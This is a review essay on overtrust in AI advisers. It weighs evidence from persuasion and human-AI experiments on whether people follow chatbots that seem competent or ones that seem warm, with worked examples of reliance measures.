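# Overtrust in competent AI systems: when people follow a capable-seeming machine rather than a friendlier one

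## Overtrust, warmth and competence: what the words mean and how they are measured

Overtrust is trust in a machine that exceeds what the machine can do in a given situation. Engineers and psychologists first worried about it in pilots and plant operators, and researchers now study it in drivers, doctors and people who ask chatbots for advice. Chatbots talk, so they can seem friendly in a way that an autopilot hardly can. This raises the question of whether people follow a machine too far because it seems capable or because it seems friendly. Older research could mostly ignore that question.

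Suppose a householder sees a brown stain spreading across the ceiling late on a Sunday and asks two chatbots what to do. The first replies in three curt sentences, gives a percentage for how often such stains come from condensation, and recommends waiting until morning. The second opens with sympathy, admits to knowing little about plumbing, mentions a family who waited and lost their ceiling, and recommends calling someone tonight. The householder can't see the pipe and has to choose between them, though neither the percentage nor the sympathy is much evidence about this pipe.

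Styles like these shape impressions, at least of human speakers. Clark, Green and Simons (2019), in *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence*, gave 235 students a short exchange in which a man asks a colleague whether to open an account with a certain bank. Students who read an answer based on customer-satisfaction figures rated the colleague 3.65 out of 5 for competence, against 3.38 from those who read about a friend's good experience there. Warmth ratings were slightly higher for the friend's story, at 3.80 against 3.70. Nobody in the experiment had to act on the advice, so it doesn't show which chatbot the householder would obey.

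### Trust, reliance and persuasion

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review for designers of automated systems. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal in an uncertain situation where they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice or leaving a task to it. In this account, beliefs about the machine lead to trust, trust leads to an intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance. But trust does not always lead to reliance. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little.

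Persuasion is a change in belief or confidence after a message. If the second chatbot leaves the householder less sure that the stain is condensation, it has persuaded them, even if they still decide to wait until morning. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for messages that someone designed to win people over, and calls the wider effect of a machine's output on a person's mind "influence".

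Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and Lee and See call trust that falls short of them distrust. They also say that trust has poor resolution if a large difference in capability changes a person's trust only slightly, and that it lacks specificity if a person trusts the machine as a whole when their trust should depend on the function. For example, someone might believe a chatbot's plumbing advice because they have seen it fix many clumsy sentences.

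In terms of behaviour, overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. A well-known form of underreliance is algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion and neglect information that contradicts it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. One possible cause is the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are objective and precise, which would favour the clipped chatbot that gives a percentage. The heuristic also has a negative form, that machines lack intuition and judgement, which may lead people to reject a sound diagnosis.

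Concern about overreliance on machines predates chatbots by decades. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people use automation and named three ways it goes wrong. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, which they said could lead people to monitor it poorly and make biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped. They said false alarms commonly cause disuse, because designers who forget how rare a fault is will set an alarm so that most of its warnings are mistaken. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the people left to do the rest of it, which they said could lead to both misuse and disuse.

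Lee and See give examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. A long record of good performance can itself make people stop monitoring a system. Real or supposed capability explains these cases well enough, without any appeal to the machine's warmth.

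Even so, Lee and See expected a system's manner to matter. They cite research in which dominant users tended to like software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this".

### Warmth and competence

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) introduced the stereotype content model, which holds that people judge social groups mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is an impression of intent, meaning how friendly, sincere and well-meaning someone seems. Competence is an impression of ability, meaning how intelligent, skilled and effective they seem. Impressions are often mixed, and people tend to pity those who seem warm but incapable and envy those who seem capable but cold. The model also predicts that high status makes a group seem competent and that competing with the perceiver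 makes it seem cold.

People also judge machines by warmth and competence. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies with 3,300 participants. In one, 99 people wrote freely about systems such as Siri, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Netflix's recommender. About 9% of what they wrote concerned warmth and 11% competence, more than any other common dimension of impression. Another 154 people rated such systems on five-point scales, on average as more competent than warm. Game-playing systems scored 3.65 for competence and 2.66 for warmth, and virtual assistants scored 3.68 and 3.11.

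McKee and colleagues also looked for what causes people to see a system as warm or competent. People saw a system as warmer when they thought its interests matched their own, and as more competent when they thought it acted independently. In one experiment, 903 people read descriptions of invented systems. Those who read that a system could act without prompting rated it as more autonomous than those who read that it waited for a human (3.42 against 2.80), and people who saw more autonomy also saw more competence. This matters for overtrust because a machine can act without prompting and still be wrong most of the time.

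Their last study put money on the table. Some 1,040 people played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with an AI co-player. Each side began a round with 10 tokens and could hand over any number of them, and every token handed over became five for the recipient. A player's payoff was therefore

$$10 - \text{tokens given} + 5 \times \text{tokens received}$$

so that keeping everything always paid best for oneself, although two generous players would both finish richer than two selfish ones. In the first round people gave more to co-players that seemed warm, and perceived competence made no detectable difference. In the second round both impressions predicted giving, warmth more strongly. It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that warmth governs reliance in general. Handing over tokens is a bet on the other player's intentions, which is exactly what warmth is an impression of. Taking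 advice about a ceiling is mainly a bet on ability.

Harris-Watson, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Social perception in Human-AI teams*, came closer to studying advice. They showed 536 people a video of one of eight AI characters, some real and some from films, and asked them to imagine it joining a team they knew. The ratings of two characters closely match the householder's dilemma. IBM's Watson scored 4.38 for competence and 3.11 for warmth, while Pepper, a sociable robot, scored 3.05 and 3.64. The researchers also asked participants how far they would recognise and use the AI's knowledge. Perceived competence predicted the answers much better than perceived warmth, with standardised coefficients of 0.58 and 0.24.

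In a second study, 185 people worked in small teams with an AI called Vero, whose lines a hidden human supplied. The researchers varied the script. Phrases about the task raised Vero's competence ratings, and phrases about teamwork raised its warmth ratings. This time, when the analysis included both ratings, competence predicted rated use of Vero's knowledge with a coefficient of 0.62, while the coefficient for warmth was 0.02. Warmth had a coefficient of 0.35 when analysed alone.

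Part of this apparent advantage for competence came from the questionnaire. Under "knowledge utilization", for example, participants rated whether the AI had expertise that the human members lacked, and a person who has just called a machine intelligent and skilful is likely to agree. Harris-Watson and colleagues also did not count how often anyone took Vero's advice, right or wrong. Studies that link warmth to trust have the opposite problem, because many warmth scales, including the one in the video study, contain the word "trustworthy". *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors the public uses for AI, does cite earlier research in which people relied more on AI that they perceived as warm.

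Impressions of warmth and competence are also hard to change separately. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that varied a language model's warmth and competence independently, at three levels each. Moving from the lowest to the highest competence raised competence ratings by 2.97 points and warmth ratings by 0.86. Moving from the lowest to the highest warmth raised warmth ratings by 2.83 points and competence ratings by 0.40. If people follow a chatbot more after an experimenter makes it friendlier, the experimenter has to check whether it also came to seem more competent.

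### Counting who follows what

When advice is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved someone. The standard tool is the *weight of advice*, which Campagner and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose the householder guesses that the repair will cost £100, an adviser estimates £140, and the householder settles on £130. The householder has moved £30 of the £40 towards the advice, so the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. Zero means no movement and one means full adoption. Some versions of the formula take absolute values, which is risky because a householder who moved away from the advice, to £70, would also score 0.75 instead of −0.75. The measure also doesn't show whether moving was wise, since the bill may come to £140 or to £90.

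When yes-or-no decisions have a known answer, researchers can measure reliance by counting. In an invented run of 100 questions, the adviser is right 80 times, and the user follows 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that the user follows, 16 out of 20, or 80%. Underreliance is the share of right advice that the user rejects, 4 out of 80, or 5%. The denominator matters because the user followed wrong advice on only 16% of all questions, but on 80% of the questions the adviser got wrong.

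The same user followed the adviser 92 times in 100, but that figure alone is not enough to show overreliance. If a better adviser were right 95 times in 100, a user could follow every right answer and no wrong one, and so have a following rate of 95% with no overreliance.

A person who appears to follow the machine may also have reached the same answer unaided. To check, experimenters ask for an answer before they show the advice and again afterwards. Suppose the user in the example began with the right answer on 60 of the 80 questions where the adviser was right, and on 12 of the 20 where it was wrong. Then 8 of the 16 wrong answers the user "followed" were the user's own mistakes from the start. In the other 8, the user gave up a right answer, the pattern that Campagner and colleagues associate with automation bias.

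| Measure | What it counts in the invented example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the advice, out of 100 | 92% |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice followed, 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Underreliance | Right advice rejected, 4 of 80 | 5% |
| Switch fraction | Initial disagreements that ended in agreement, 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers corrected on right advice, 16 of 20 | 80% |
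| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice, 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Accuracy | Right answers before and after advice | 72%, then 80% |

The advice raised this user's score from 72% to 80%, with 16 right answers gained and 8 lost. The adviser alone would also have scored 80%, so a user who could not tell its good answers from its bad ones would have done just as well by following all of them. That user's overreliance would be 100%, but they would not be overtrusting the adviser if they correctly believed it was right four times in five. Showing overtrust requires a measure of what the user expects, such as how many of the 100 answers they think the adviser got right, which can then be compared with the 80 it did get right.

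In real data, agreement with an AI can be high even when the AI's influence is low. Campagner and colleagues applied a set of such measures to four studies of medical diagnosis, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but an index of how much agreement grew after the clinicians saw the AI's output never exceeded 0.27.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found 22 that met their criteria. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight underreliance. Ten judged reliance by the final decision alone, and another ten used the two relative measures in the table, which require a first answer. The body of their review defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in the appendix counts only right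 first answers that the user gave up for wrong ones, and divides by all initial disagreements. For the invented user, that formula gives 8 out of 32, or 25%, while the simpler share gives 80%. Two experiments can therefore report very different overreliance for identical behaviour, so the denominators need to be checked before the results are compared.

Trust questionnaires do not fill the gap, since Raees and Papangelis found that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. The experiments also differ from everyday problems such as a leaking ceiling. Twenty of the 22 relied on lay participants, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used simulated AI. The tasks included naming birds, solving mazes and judging hotel reviews. Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, argue that the field largely overlooks realistic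 decisions. Most of the measures also assume one fixed right answer, which the user either accepts or rejects. But a chatbot's reply can be partly right and partly wrong, and a person can act on either part.

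## A neutral chatbot and a friendly one argue against flood experts

A product review can be more persuasive when it comes from a group people see as able but cold than from one they see as kind but less able. Linne, Schäfer and Bohner (2022) found this in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, in which they gave 92 people, mostly university students, the same review of a shower foam. They told each person it drew on comments from 153 members of one group: lawyers, career women, housewives, disabled people or students.

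Participants rated lawyers and career women at 5.61 out of 7 for competence and 3.67 for warmth, and housewives and disabled people at 4.23 and 5.03. Their ratings of how likely they were to buy and recommend the foam averaged 3.49 when the review came from the competent but cold groups and 2.45 when it came from the warm but less competent ones. The average was 3.40 when the review came from students, whom participants saw as much warmer than lawyers, so adding warmth to competence did not raise the ratings. All these averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so no group made the foam very attractive.

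In a pilot study, people had thought housewives knew the most about the product. A general impression of ability seems to have influenced people more than knowledge of the subject did. Lee and See describe a similar lack of specificity in people's trust in machines.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Only 16 to 24 people read each group's version, and Linne and colleagues estimated that the study had a 66% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

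### Source cues and motives

A source cue is something about the speaker that a listener uses to judge the message. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) proposed that people often rely on rules of thumb about the source, such as that experts are usually right or that people agree with those they like. Chaiken expected them to do this mainly when little is at stake for them, because weighing arguments takes effort.

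To test this, Chaiken had students read an interview in which a university administrator praised or insulted undergraduates and then gave either two or six arguments for a proposal, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that proposal at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different topic. The first group changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likeability made no difference. The second group changed their opinions more when the administrator was likeable, regardless of the number of arguments.

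A chatbot could therefore gain from seeming expert or from seeming likeable. Linne and colleagues suggested that when a source has only one of these qualities, its influence depends on the listener's motive. Someone with an accuracy motive wants to hold the correct view and would look for signs of competence, while someone with a connectedness motive wants to get on with others and would look for signs of warmth. If so, a friendly chatbot would have more influence on a person who wants company than on one who wants to know the right dose of a medicine.

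Their second study tried to create the two motives in 203 people. Before reading the review, everyone imagined going through a net of ropes strung between trees. Half imagined taking great care not to touch any rope, while the other half imagined crossing hand in hand with other players, with no penalty for touching a rope. As Linne and colleagues had predicted, the competent but cold groups persuaded more than the warm but less competent groups after the careful crossing, and less after the shared one.

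This result is weak. The interaction between source and motive was only just significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .046), and a test across all six combinations of source and motive found no significant differences (p = .33). Participants also rated separate aspects of the foam, such as how well it cleaned, and the warm groups gave higher ratings overall (5.59 to 5.11). In the first study, the competent groups had given higher ratings on the same measure (5.61 to 4.52). Imagining some ropes is also very different from wanting accurate advice about one's own money or health.

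Other research gives the idea some support. Zawisza and Pittard (2015) ran three small experiments on advertising and found that competence mattered more for products that buyers care about, while warmth worked better on highly anxious people. Wolf, von Hecker and Maio (2017), in *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception*, found that people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to prefer groups stereotyped as competent, while people who seek out emotion tended to prefer groups stereotyped as warm. Either trait could matter more to the householder with the stained ceiling, who wants to know whether a pipe is leaking but may also be frightened.

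### The flood barrier

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, drew on the shower-foam studies to explain a chatbot experiment. Their 407 participants, recruited in the United Kingdom, read about Harborview, an invented city with a worsening flood problem. The city was considering StormShield, a system of barriers that would adjust automatically when sensors predicted a change in water level. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

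Participants then questioned an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Yazan and colleagues had instructed it to argue that the experts exaggerated the risks, and had written its counterarguments in advance so that everyone saw the same ones. They had also told it not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, although its answers ended by encouraging the participant to re-evaluate the budget. Participants did not know about these instructions. After the chat, participants made the decision again and updated their confidence.

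Only the presentation of the answers varied. The neutral assistant answered in one sentence, explained the answer in three bullet points and closed with the line about re-evaluating. The warm assistant used the same structure but added emojis and an opening greeting that praised the question, such as "Great question". Within each tone, half of the participants got answers tailored to their work, studies or hobbies. The assistant told them it would explain the matter in terms of their background, then used analogies and vocabulary from that field. A gardener, for instance, might have read about flood risk in terms of drainage.

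Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how much participants' confidence in the experts fell, and reliance by whether they switched from approving the budget to rejecting it.

| Assistant | Warmth rating (1–7) | Fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 4.24 | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, personal references | 4.73 | 4.4 | 54% |
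| Warm, no personal references | 5.37 | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, personal references | 5.46 | 8.2 | 56% |

The plain neutral assistant lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only personal references made the assistant between 7 and 8 points less persuasive. Adding both reversed much of that loss, and the remaining difference from the plain neutral version was too small to distinguish from chance.

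The effect of warmth therefore depended on whether the answers were personal. An interaction of this kind is a difference between two differences, here the effect of warmth with personal references minus its effect without them:

$$(8.2 - 4.4) - (4.0 - 11.5) = 3.8 + 7.5 = 11.3$$

Adjusted for participants' personality, AI literacy and chatbot use, the figure was 11.7 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 21.1). The interaction is probably real, but it could be small or very large.

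The experiment supports the claim that greetings and emojis made the assistant less persuasive when it did not refer to the user. It does not show that friendliness makes chatbots less persuasive in general, because averaged over answers with and without personal references, warmth reduced the fall in confidence by only 1.9 points, which could easily be chance.

### Confidence moved with tone, but decisions did not

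Before the chat, 291 of the 407 participants approved the experts' budget. Afterwards, 166 of those 291 (57%) rejected it, while only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it now approved. Overall approval fell from 71% to 33%.

The assistant's tone made almost no difference to how many people switched. Of those who first approved the budget, 80 out of 140 (57%) switched after talking to a neutral assistant and 86 out of 151 (57%) after talking to a warm one. With groups of this size, the experiment could still have missed a true difference of about 11 percentage points in either direction.

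A shift of a few points on a 100-point confidence scale may not be enough to change a yes-or-no decision. A person can also respect an evaluation and still think the budget is too large. Average confidence in the experts was still 60 out of 100 after the chat, even though two-thirds of participants now rejected their recommendation. Yazan and colleagues add that a wrong decision about Harborview had no consequences for anyone, so participants may have cared little about their uncertainty. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes another experiment by the same team, on searching for information, in which warmth did increase agreement with incorrect chatbot answers.

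Participants' characteristics predicted their decisions better than the assistant's style did. Agreeable people were less likely to end up rejecting the budget. People who said they were familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more likely to reject it, although they rated the assistant as less honest and more biased. Yazan and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. These people may have overrated their own judgement of the advice, or they may have used the assistant's arguments without thinking highly of it.

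The 57% is easy to overinterpret because every participant talked to an assistant that argued against the experts. No comparison group simply decided a second time, read the same counterarguments on a plain page, or heard them from a person. The experts spoke first and never got to reply. Many people might have changed their minds after a one-sided rebuttal from any source. Yazan and colleagues suggest that users are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, but their study can't distinguish deference to a machine from agreement with the last arguments heard.

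The reversals don't count as overreliance either, because Yazan and colleagues deliberately made neither side the correct one. The assistant may have talked people out of a wasteful budget or a necessary one. The experiment shows that a chatbot can quickly change many decisions on an unfamiliar subject, but not whether those decisions got worse.

People may have been easier to persuade because the scheme was unfamiliar. In *The Effects of Source Credibility*, Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010) combined 54 data sets from persuasion experiments that measured attitudes at least twice. They tested whether a credible source matters more to people who are less able or less motivated to think about the message. It did, but only when people had no prior attitude and could not form one from the message itself. In those cases the effect of credibility faded quickly; the second measurement came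 about two weeks later on average. People have no prior attitude toward an invented flood scheme. Yazan and colleagues measured confidence only once after the chat, so nobody knows whether the differences between the assistants would have lasted.

### Was it competence?

Yazan and colleagues offer the shower-foam result as one explanation for their own. Judging a flood budget calls for accuracy, and the neutral assistant may have seemed competent but cold, the combination that did best with accuracy-minded readers. This explanation is plausible, but their data do little to support it.

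The researchers did not vary the assistant's competence or ask participants how able or knowledgeable it seemed. The nearest measure is a scale they call "competent trust". Its three items cover whether the assistant gives unbiased information, is honest and has integrity. These all concern sincerity, which is part of warmth in the stereotype content model. The mix-up has a long history, since, as Clark and colleagues note, persuasion researchers usually define a credible source as one that has expertise and lacks ulterior motives. The plain neutral assistant scored highest on the scale, at 5.09 out of 7 against 4.79 to 4.87 for the others, but the differences were not significant.

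Participants rated both neutral versions of the assistant above the midpoint for warmth, whereas lawyers and career women in the shower-foam study fell below it. A colder manner also can't be the whole explanation, because the warmest assistant would then have persuaded least, and it came second.

The accuracy motive is also an assumption, because Yazan and colleagues did not measure what participants wanted. One could use Chaiken's account to argue the opposite, since participants had nothing at stake in Harborview and would not have to discuss it later, conditions under which likeability should have helped.

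Other features of the answers may explain the result. The friendly chatbot expressed warmth through greetings, praise and emojis, and Yazan and colleagues cite research in which emoticons lowered perceived competence in formal settings without raising perceived warmth. Praise and personal references may also have made participants suspect that someone was trying to persuade them. A chatbot that showed warmth by asking what worried the user might have had a different effect.

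Personal references also lengthened the answers from about 98 words to 119 but added nothing about the budget. Irrelevant detail can dilute an argument, and Yazan and colleagues point out that language models persuade better when their arguments are dense with information. Warmth and personal references both made the text easier to read, so the most persuasive assistant's answers were the hardest to read.

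When Yazan and colleagues controlled for readability, the separate effects of warmth and personal references were no longer significant. Controlling for length alone removed the effect of personal references but not that of warmth. The style instructions also changed readability, so a statistical adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of style from that of readability. It is therefore unclear whether participants responded to friendliness or to simpler sentences.

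The interaction remained after all of these adjustments. Length can't explain it, because personal references added the same number of words to warm and neutral answers. Readability can't easily explain the ranking either, since the assistant that ranked second produced the most readable text. Yazan and colleagues suggest that remarks about a person's hobbies suit a chatty assistant but are jarring from a formal one. That would explain the pattern, but they did not ask participants whether the answers felt natural.

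### Two kinds of trust with opposite signs

Yazan and colleagues also measured "emotional trust", meaning how secure, comfortable and content participants felt about relying on the assistant. Each extra point of competent trust was associated with a 3.5-point larger fall in confidence in the experts, while each extra point of emotional trust was associated with a 2.9-point smaller fall.

The two ratings shared about 60% of their variation, so most people who scored the assistant high on one scale also scored it high on the other. For someone who rated it a point higher on both, the predicted change in confidence was only about half a point. The opposite signs therefore describe people whose two ratings differed. Such estimates can shift a good deal from one sample to the next, so these are only limited evidence that people follow machines they think well of and resist machines they feel comfortable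 with.

In the analysis of decisions, competent trust again predicted siding with the assistant, while emotional trust had no detectable effect. Participants filled in both scales after their second decision, so someone who had just sided with the assistant had a reason to call it honest. Neither tone nor personal references detectably changed either kind of trust, so trust doesn't explain why one assistant lowered confidence in the experts more than another.

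A study of charitable giving shows that such correlations can mislead. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat with a fundraising agent for an invented wildlife charity and then decide how much of a notional €10 to donate. The agent had one of eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive stance, and rational or emotional reasoning. Participants who rated the agent one point more competent gave €0.92 more, while ratings of its benevolence did not predict donations.

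That is weaker evidence than it looks that perceived competence drives behaviour. When Genç and colleagues varied the agent's personality, ratings of competence differed significantly between the eight versions, but donations did not. Pessimistic agents seemed less competent than optimistic ones, yet they tended to raise slightly more money. The ratings were also collected after the donation, so people who had decided to give may have rated the agent more kindly as a result.

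*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* avoids part of this problem by varying a chatbot's competence directly, and separately from its warmth. Among the 58 participants, moving from the lowest to the highest competence raised trust ratings by 2.31 points on a 7-point scale, while the same change in warmth raised them by 0.60. Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, but competence had no significant effect on how human it seemed.

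Most of the gain in trust, 1.97 of the 2.31 points, came between the lowest and middle levels of competence. People sensibly withhold trust from a chatbot that seems inept, but the result is weaker evidence of how they choose between capable ones, like the assistants in the flood experiment, which all wrote fluent answers with the same arguments. The 58 people also made no decisions on the chatbot's advice, so their ratings don't show whether they would have followed it.

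### Supportive and precise advice when more is at stake

Su's student thesis at the University of Washington, *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, comes closer to ordinary advice. Su asked 227 adults in the United States to read a conversation between a chatbot and a woman named Anna, who had either received a security alert about her Google account or noticed a change in how many bus passengers wore masks. Each story had a high-risk and a low-risk version. In the high-risk security story, for example, Anna was in her sixties and her login details had leaked, while in the low-risk one she was a student who had received a general notice about data breaches.

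The precise chatbot gave a short numbered list of instructions. The supportive one acknowledged Anna's unease, asked what worried her most, gave much the same steps in gentler words and offered further help. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the advice if they were in Anna's place. They also rated their cognitive trust, which covered the chatbot's professionalism and competence, and their affective trust, which covered whether it seemed caring and easy to confide in. Su's cognitive trust scale is closer to a measure of perceived competence than the scale in the flood experiment is.

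Cognitive trust predicted the intention to follow the advice at both levels of risk, but affective trust predicted it only when the risk was low. In the low-risk stories, each extra point of affective trust was associated with a 0.29-point increase in that intention on a 7-point scale. In the high-risk stories the figure was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two figures was significant (p = .011).

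This fits the idea that people who badly need a correct answer look for competence. It also suggests that the worry about friendly chatbots has limits, since feeling cared for seemed to matter little once Anna had more to lose.

The thesis doesn't support a much stronger conclusion than that. Participants saw only a slight difference between the two styles, rating the supportive chatbot 5.69 for supportiveness and the precise one 5.36. The supportive replies were also several times longer. The results didn't support Su's hypotheses that risk would strengthen the effect of style on trust, so the main finding rests on correlations between ratings rather than on the experiment's changes to the chatbot. Risk was also confounded with age, because the high-risk Anna was always an older woman and the low-risk Anna was always a student.

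Participants also stated only an intention on someone else's behalf, and did not have to change a password or put on a mask themselves. Su's chatbots gave sensible advice in every version, such as changing the password and checking the account for unfamiliar logins, so the results can't show whether people who look for competence when the stakes are high would have noticed bad advice.

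## Humanlike agents that people liked and machine-like agents that they followed

In a series of experiments at the Georgia Institute of Technology, people preferred AI agents that seemed human but were more likely to follow ones that seemed robotic. Sidney Scott-Sharoni, a psychologist who had recently earned a doctorate there, had expected people to follow the agents they liked.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer and decided whether to change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less they changed their answers. The second experiment used a voice agent and moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant charges too little for a meal. Participants again liked the humanlike agent better and listened more to the robotic one.

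In the third experiment, participants played a prisoner's dilemma against an agent. Scott-Sharoni predicted that they would retaliate if a humanlike agent failed to cooperate. People who played against a humanlike agent did become less cooperative over time, while those who played against a robotic agent cooperated at a steady rate. In the last experiment, people in a simulated self-driving car did not consistently obey either kind of agent.

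Only the trivia and the moral choices clearly show people following a machine-like agent more. A player who stops cooperating with a selfish opponent isn't rejecting advice, so the prisoner's dilemma and McKee and colleagues' token game don't test whether people follow an agent's advice. The car task came closest to a real safety problem, and people did not reliably obey the robotic agent there either. Georgia Tech nevertheless concludes that "robotic beats relatable" when safety and compliance are the goal.

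The university's account gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the robotic agent's lead could be large or trivial. It also doesn't report how often the agents were right. If the robotic agent gave good answers, the people who followed it were sensible, and those who resisted the humanlike one relied on it too little. A robotic guide dog, one of the university's examples, can help only if its owner follows it.

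The trivia result also concerns how humanlike each participant thought the agent was. Some people may be quick to see a chatbot as humanlike and also stubborn about their own answers. If so, giving the agent a flatter manner wouldn't make them follow it more.

### Automation bias and its weak point

Georgia Tech attributes the pattern to automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to see machines as more objective than humans, though that belief is more precisely called the machine heuristic. Both of Scott-Sharoni's agents were machines, but the robotic one would have reminded people of this more often, which may have led them to think of machines as not making careless mistakes.

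If this is right, the robotic agent should do best on questions with a correct answer. *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks* (Hedrih, 2023) reports research that fits this, in which participants conformed more to an AI than to a human when counting things, but more to the human when interpreting an image. The trivia experiment fits too. The restaurant bill is harder to explain, because people who think machines lack judgement should have listened less to a robotic voice on a moral choice. Perhaps people see an undercharged bill as a matter of arithmetic.

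A more basic problem is that sounding robotic is not the same as being competent, or even seeming competent. The university's account does not mention whether participants thought the robotic agent was more able, and the flood experiment had the same gap. In the trivia study, participants may instead have found the humanlike agent's chattiness distracting, or felt freer to disagree with an agent that seemed like an equal.

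Some older evidence suggests that competence is what matters. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) reviews studies in which people answered questions alongside a computer, a robot or a human. It concludes that people conformed more when the task was hard and when the agent seemed good at it, and that the type of agent mattered less.

### A quiz in which the human voice did best

A similar quiz at Leiden University produced a different ranking. In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) gave 163 people 20 multiple-choice questions, with 30 seconds for each. After each first answer, right or wrong, an assistant tried to make the participant doubt it, either by offering a selective fact that pointed to another option or by merely asking whether they were sure. The assistant never hinted at the correct answer. Participants then answered again.

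The assistant was really a script. One group read its remarks as text, another heard them in a synthetic voice, and a third heard them from a voice actor who sometimes said "oh" or "uhm". People changed 19% of their answers after reading the text, 23% after hearing the synthetic voice and 30% after hearing the actor.

Only the gap between the human voice and text was statistically significant. The difference between the two voices was 6.9 percentage points in the human voice's favour, with a 95% confidence interval of −2.5 to 16.2, so the robotic voice could have had a small advantage in this quiz, but a large one is unlikely.

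Schreuter and colleagues counted every changed answer, including lucky switches to the right one, so their percentages aren't rates of overreliance. They also had no group that answered twice without remarks from the assistant, and some people change their minds on a second look anyway. Participants who said they knew about AI technology changed their answers less often, the reverse of the pattern in the flood experiment.

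Schreuter and colleagues think people conformed mainly because the assistant seemed credible, perhaps because it might have had access to the internet. That doesn't explain why the human voice did better, and their questionnaire didn't measure how able or friendly the assistant seemed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people taking advice from several AIs at once, cites earlier work in which a human voice and confident expressions made an AI seem a more reliable source. Perceived competence may therefore explain both results, if people took a human voice as a sign of competence in Leiden and a robotic manner as one at Georgia Tech. But because this explanation can fit opposite results so easily, it needs support from a direct measure of perceived competence.

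*More Isn't Always Better* also tested human-likeness directly, using features such as names, pictures and conversational tone. Any pressure to conform that these features created was too weak to have a robust effect on the accuracy of people's decisions, although some people seemed more inclined than others to go along with the advisers to fit in.

The effect of human-likeness may also depend on who the users are. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found that humanlike design led people to attribute more human traits to an AI (anthropomorphism), but that its effects on engagement and trust differed between countries. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that effect from two experiments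 with 2,065 people. The humanlike chatbots influenced these women partly by seeming more trustworthy. The outcome was persuasion, so the finding doesn't contradict Scott-Sharoni's results about decisions, but it does count against any general rule that people resist machines that seem human.

### Crediting a machine with intelligence or with feelings

When people call a machine humanlike, they may mean that it can think or that it can feel. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured these beliefs separately and compared them with whether people followed the machine's advice. The researchers asked 410 adults in the United States 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw a choice attributed to ChatGPT and could switch to it. These choices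 came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, so the researchers could control the advice.

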